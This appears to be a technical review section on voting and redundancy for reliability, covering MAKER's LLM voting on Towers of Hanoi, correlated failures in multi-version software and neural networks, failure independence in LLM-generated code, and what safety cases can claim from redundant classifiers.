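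MAKER keeps asking the same model for the next step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which right and wrong votes change places. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

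P = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ].

If voting gets each of s equally difficult steps right with probability P, the chance of making no errors is Pˢ. When a single vote is correct with probability p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per step, which gives a 37% chance of completing a million steps without error. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. This takes only slightly more than three votes per step on average, because the first three nearly always agree. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

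Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system completed every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, and a required lead of three votes.

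The result depends on the right answer being more likely than any wrong one at every step. If the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%, voting until one answer leads by three votes would make the system right only 7% of the time. The task also has to divide into small steps, each with a single correct answer. The prompt in the experiment contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to apply it. Meyerson and colleagues leave finding such a strategy, or a suitable division into steps, to future work.

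Voting also requires errors to be largely independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random steps, the model never got the same step wrong in two separate runs. But in the full experiment, before the filtering described below, the first two votes were both wrong at far more steps than a uniform error rate would predict. Some steps were harder for the model for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer at a particular step, requiring a three-vote lead would yield the right move there only 23% of the time, regardless of how reliable the model was on the other million steps.

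MAKER reduces this risk by discarding any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format before it counts as a vote, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such cases. Long answers were right only about 90% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but removing them and the badly formatted ones reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes if this filtering is not enough.

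The experiment did not include deliberate hardware faults, but the formula can be used to estimate the effect of a persistent one. If a faulty copy that was always wrong cast a third of the votes, chosen at random, and all wrong votes gave the same answer, the chance that a vote is right would fall from 99.9% to 66.6%. To complete the puzzle with a probability of 95%, the system would then need a lead of 25 votes and an average of about 75 votes per step. Finding and removing the faulty copy would be far more efficient.

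### When one cause affects every vote

Copies can also fail together because they rely on the same bad information, such as a false document that a search tool retrieved for all of them. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates the effect for nine workers that vote on a yes/no question. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure raises that rate to 80%. Within each kind of case, the workers' errors are independent.

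Shared failures raise the error rate of a nine-worker majority vote from 1.96% to 11.57%. Adding more workers would help very little, because the error rate cannot fall below 10%, the share of cases in which most workers tend to be wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for the mix of easy and hard questions, but here a bad document is what makes a case hard.

Shared failures also make a unanimous vote less reliable. Nine matching votes are wrong about four times in a million without shared failures, but 10% of the time with them. If workers are wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure instead of 80%, the figure rises to 24%, because unanimous votes are then more likely during a shared failure than under normal conditions.

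When an operator can check only some of the votes, starting with the closest ones is not always best. Krishnamaneni tested this approach with a checker that is wrong 2% of the time. In the 80% case, checking the closest 26% of votes reduced the system's error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking the same number at random. In the 90% case, checking close votes was worse than checking at random (9.98% against 9.41%). The best policy started with the unanimous votes and reached 6.73%.

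These calculations use invented error rates, not measurements of real models. To choose the right policy, an operator would need to know how often shared failures occur and how strongly they mislead the copies. The operator can't learn this from the votes alone and would have to check a sample of them, including unanimous ones, against trusted answers.

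## Voting among differently built or trained networks

Voting among copies cannot correct an error that they all learned in training. To guard against such errors, engineers can replace the copies with versions, which are networks that do the same task but differ in design, training data or training method. If one version never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs but two others did, those two can outvote it.

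Healthy versions disagree more often than healthy copies of one network, so a disagreement between versions is weaker evidence of a hardware fault. The benefit of using different versions is also uncertain, because it depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when they began to write several versions of critical programs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

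In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students had instructions not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. (Ammann and Knight later used faults from these programs in their work on altered inputs.)

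An earlier trial with the same problem had produced false alarms, because correct programs that calculated in a different order got slightly different numbers. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision.

They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 results from each run with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed. The average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs and the worst on 0.97%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

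Voting would still have helped. Their counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for an average program alone. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about one input in a million. Voting would thus have reduced failures by a factor of about 19, compared with more than 600 under independence.

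About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. A shared teacher cannot explain the common faults, because the ones that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities. The two researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. For the same reason, identical copies of a network vote wrongly together on hard questions.

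### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, and three of his former students at UCLA criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment as a casual classroom exercise with a small problem and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

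Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs and two different mistakes can produce wrong outputs for the same input. In their own experiment, some of the faults that made programs fail together seemed unrelated and were in quite different parts of the code. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures coincided. In defense of their programs' quality, they noted that the programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so many algorithms and variables that it left the programmers little room to differ.

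The best evidence on their side was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs, developed at four universities by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and an average trio, voting together, on 0.02%, so voting again brought a large improvement.

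The critics were right that results from one small problem and a class of students cannot be generalized to all software, and the original paper had limited its conclusion in the same way. But the critics offered no measurements of joint failures to support their own view. Using several versions could still be worthwhile given both sides' experiments, but neither side's results support calculating reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

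### Two networks that read digits

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tried the same idea with two small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. One was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The other was convolutional and scanned the image with small filters. Both were trained on the same 60,000 MNIST images and then classified another 10,000.

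The fully connected network misclassified 1.60% of the test images and the convolutional one 0.42%. Their joint results follow from the rates Doran and Reif report.

| Result | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 98.23% |
| Both wrong, same digit | 0.19% |
| Both wrong, different digits | 0.06% |
| Only the fully connected network wrong | 1.35% |
| Only the convolutional network wrong | 0.17% |

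If their errors had been independent, both networks would have misread the same image less than 0.007% of the time, or less than once in 10,000 images. In fact, the fully connected network misread 25 of the 42 images that the convolutional network misread, and gave the same wrong digit for 19 of those 25.

A comparator that accepts only matching answers would output the wrong digit for 0.19% of images, less than half of the convolutional network's own error rate. It would give no answer for the 1.58% of images on which the networks disagree, although the convolutional network was right in 85% of those cases. The comparator is therefore suitable when a person can read the digits it rejects. If the system must always answer, it would be better to use the convolutional network alone.

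The pair is also a poor detector of hardware faults. When Doran and Reif gave one network the same image 10,000 times, its output never changed, so a single mismatch between two copies of it would prove a fault. Now suppose the two different networks run side by side, and one pair in 10,000 has a fault that always changes the digit. A mismatch then raises the probability of a fault from 0.01% to only about 0.6%, and an operator would investigate about 160 mismatches for every fault. An engineer could keep both kinds of protection by running two copies of each version. Checking that the copies match exactly would catch hardware faults, and comparing the versions would catch some of the learned errors, but the system would need four networks instead of two.

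Networks of the same design share more of their errors. Two fully connected networks that differed only in the number of bits they used for intermediate results gave the same wrong digit on 1.12% of the images. These shared errors made up 74% of the better network's errors. The share was 45% for the mixed pair and 50% to 64% for pairs of convolutional networks.

Doran and Reif also added together the scores that two convolutional networks gave to each digit. The best pair read 99.66% of the images correctly, five more per 10,000 than the better of its two networks alone. They also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training images. Adding those networks' scores gave 99.57% accuracy, compared with 99.58% for a single network trained on all the images, so dividing the data did not improve accuracy.

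### What makes networks fail differently

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) compares the effects of varying networks' training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights. The researchers trained pairs of convolutional networks to recognise letters or small photographs, then measured the correlation, ρ, between their errors.

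Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. With the letters, the correlation stayed at 0.71 as long as both networks learned from the same data. Separate data reduced it to about 0.58. But the networks trained on separate data were also less accurate, which cancelled the gain. If both networks have the error rate p, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

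The table applies this formula to pairs that had all three features in common and pairs that had none.

| Task | In common | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All three | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | None | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | All three | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs | None | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% | 11% |

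Two networks with nothing in common were therefore both wrong at least as often as two with everything in common. Lower correlation helps only if the networks stay accurate.

Errors coincided most when the networks were confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most certain half, the correlation was 0.98 or higher, even for pairs with nothing in common. In the most uncertain eighth, it was about 0.27. Errors are rare when networks are certain, but a second network would have caught hardly any of them.

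They also tried to make the networks differ by penalising each one during training for favouring the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

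Giving the networks different views worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues used three-dimensional models of digits and trained each of five networks on pictures taken from a different angle. The networks' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. The networks were right 75% of the time on average, and the best was right 82% of the time, but adding their scores raised accuracy to 89%. By comparison, five networks trained on the same pictures of letters reached 92% together and 91% alone. A second angle can add information missing from the first, unlike a mirrored or blurred copy of the same picture.

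Even so, the errors were not independent. At least three of the five networks were right on 82% of the digits, whereas the binomial formula predicts 90% for independent errors. The digits were also a toy substitute for a real car's sensors. A camera and a radar differ far more than two views of one object from different angles, and Gottschalk and colleagues did not measure how often camera and radar networks fail together.

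### When the best network loses the vote

Voting can make a system worse than its best version alone. Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* compares three classifiers on the MNIST digits: a convolutional network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a support vector machine, which separates the classes by a boundary as far as possible from the training examples. The best of the three was right on 98.91% of the test images. At least one of the three was right on 99.34%, a measure Machida calls the coverage of errors.

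All three classifiers were therefore wrong on 66 of the 10,000 images, and the best one was wrong on 109, so the other two could correct at most 43 of its errors. A majority vote may correct fewer, because it corrects the best classifier only when both of the others are right. It also adds errors wherever the two weaker classifiers are both wrong and the best one is right. Voting beats the best classifier only if it corrects more errors than it adds. For instance, if the vote corrects 40 of the best classifier's errors, but the other two are both wrong on 60 images that the best one classifies correctly, the vote gets 20 more images wrong than the best classifier does.

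Machida's reliability model for three versions is based on these overlaps between the sets of errors, and it confirms that a majority vote does not always improve on the best model. He concludes that versions are useful primarily for detecting errors. When coverage is high, at least one version's output will usually differ from a wrong answer, even if the voter cannot tell which version is right. But as versions are added, all of them are right on fewer images, so the system also flags more of its correct answers as possible errors.

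### Restoring versions while the system runs

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues combined different networks with periodic repair in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025). They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, LeNet and ResNet50, to recognise German traffic signs. The networks were right on 96.0%, 93.0% and 92.1% of the test pictures. They then corrupted some of the weights to imitate hardware faults and attacks, which lowered the accuracies to between 75% and 77%.

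They used these measurements in a mathematical model of a system in which a healthy network first becomes corrupted and later stops responding. Each step takes 1,523 seconds on average, based on an earlier estimate for self-driving cars. The system always reloads a network that has stopped responding. In the version with periodic repair, every 300 seconds it also reloads another randomly chosen network from a safe place in memory, which removes any unnoticed corruption in that network.

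| Networks in the system | Reliability without periodic repair | Reliability with periodic repair |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Periodic repair helped in every case. Reloading the original weights reverses only corruption that occurs after training, so it would not fix errors the network learned in training or a damaged chip.

Two networks did better than three because Wen and colleagues do not count a skipped decision as a failure, and the two-network system skips a decision whenever its networks disagree. They found that pairs of networks shared, on average, 44% of the less accurate network's errors. With that overlap and the average error rate of 6.3%, two healthy networks would both be right about 90% of the time, disagree 7% of the time and both be wrong 2.8% of the time. Skipping decisions helps a car that can wait for the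 next picture, but a car that has to decide at once would get a right answer less often from two networks than from one.

The 98.9% reliability that Wen and colleagues report for three healthy networks is probably too high. The expression in their model multiplies one part of the failure probability by the error rate a second time. With their measured averages, the formula they cite for three voters whose errors overlap gives 94.1%, barely above the 93.7% of an average network and below AlexNet's 96.0%. A correction would widen the lead of two networks over three and reduce the benefit of adding the third.

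### Programs written by language models

Language models have revived interest in writing several versions of a program, because an extra version now costs very little. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked whether such programs fail independently. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and ran harder tests on the rest. Two programs by the same model correspond to the answers of two copies of a network that draw their random numbers independently, and programs by different models correspond to the answers of differently built or trained networks.

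To measure what voting achieved, they defined redundancy effectiveness:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of one program) / (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of one program).

A program or a vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Effectiveness is the gain in reliability from voting divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and it is negative when voting lowers reliability. In the study, reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The effectiveness with five programs was 0.44, so independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95.

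| Programs that vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt hardly helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Mixing models helped most, but the benefit depended on which models were combined. The pair whose failures coincided least, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. One pair of weaker models had a negative effectiveness with five programs.

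No pair was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Machida described this problem, which makes it sensible to test the best model alone before paying for several.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found that different failures can come from the same mistake. In one problem, programs had to use the arrangement of values on a grid to determine whether the values were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the arrangement. Knight and Leveson had found the reverse, that unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. An engineer therefore cannot use the code alone, or a few failures, to judge how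 independent two versions are.

The calculation of independent failures treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from tests that are hard for every program rather than from models that reason alike. Either way, the voter loses the same amount of reliability. A more serious limit is that the study left out the largest models available. Its stronger models shared fewer failures with the others than its weaker ones did, but the results do not show whether this continues among the most capable systems.

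### How much a safety case can count on

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers have long used pairs of different programs in safety cases. According to Knight and Leveson, the Airbus A310 used two programs on different microprocessors to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could continue the flight and land with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the results differed. In both cases, engineers need to show only that the programs seldom make the same error at the same time and that stopping is safe.

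Doran and Reif point out that most neural networks that classify objects have no output for "don't know", so they label every picture, right or wrong, and a wrong label counts as a dangerous failure. With a second version of the network, the system can treat a disagreement between the two as "undecided". The gain in safety depends on how often both versions are wrong on the same picture.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled pictures it would take to show directly that a self-driving car recognises its surroundings safely enough. In Germany in 2019, human drivers covered at least 250 million kilometres for each fatal accident they caused. If an automated car must be ten times safer, and recognition errors may account for half of the remaining risk, a demonstration with 95% confidence would require about 1.5 trillion labelled pictures, even with only one picture every ten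 metres and no fatal errors. At five minutes a picture and the German minimum wage, the labelling would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of the country's annual economic output.

Two independent networks would make the task manageable. If a detection by either network is enough, the system fails only when both miss the same road user. Each network's failure rate can then be as high as the square root of the rate permitted for the system. For example, two independent networks that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million. Testing both separately would take about 52 million pictures.

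The saving disappears quickly when the networks' errors are correlated. For rare failures, the probability that both networks fail is approximately ρp + p², so even a small correlation ρ can make the first term larger than the second. With a correlation of 0.01, the developers would need 37 billion pictures. Networks that were given the digits from different angles had a correlation of 0.25, which would raise the number to about 900 billion, not much less than for a single network.

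Developers also cannot assume that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving it low enough takes about as many labelled pictures as testing the whole system directly. Knight and Leveson had made a similar objection about aircraft, where regulators expect no more than about one critical failure in a billion flight hours. They knew of no demonstration that several versions of a program could guarantee such a rate. Measured joint failures can support a claim about rates high enough to observe in a test, such as the 0.19% of digits for which Doran and Reif's pair gave the same wrong answer. A claim about rates too low to observe would have to assume that failures are independent, which the experiments on programs, image classifiers and language models have all contradicted.
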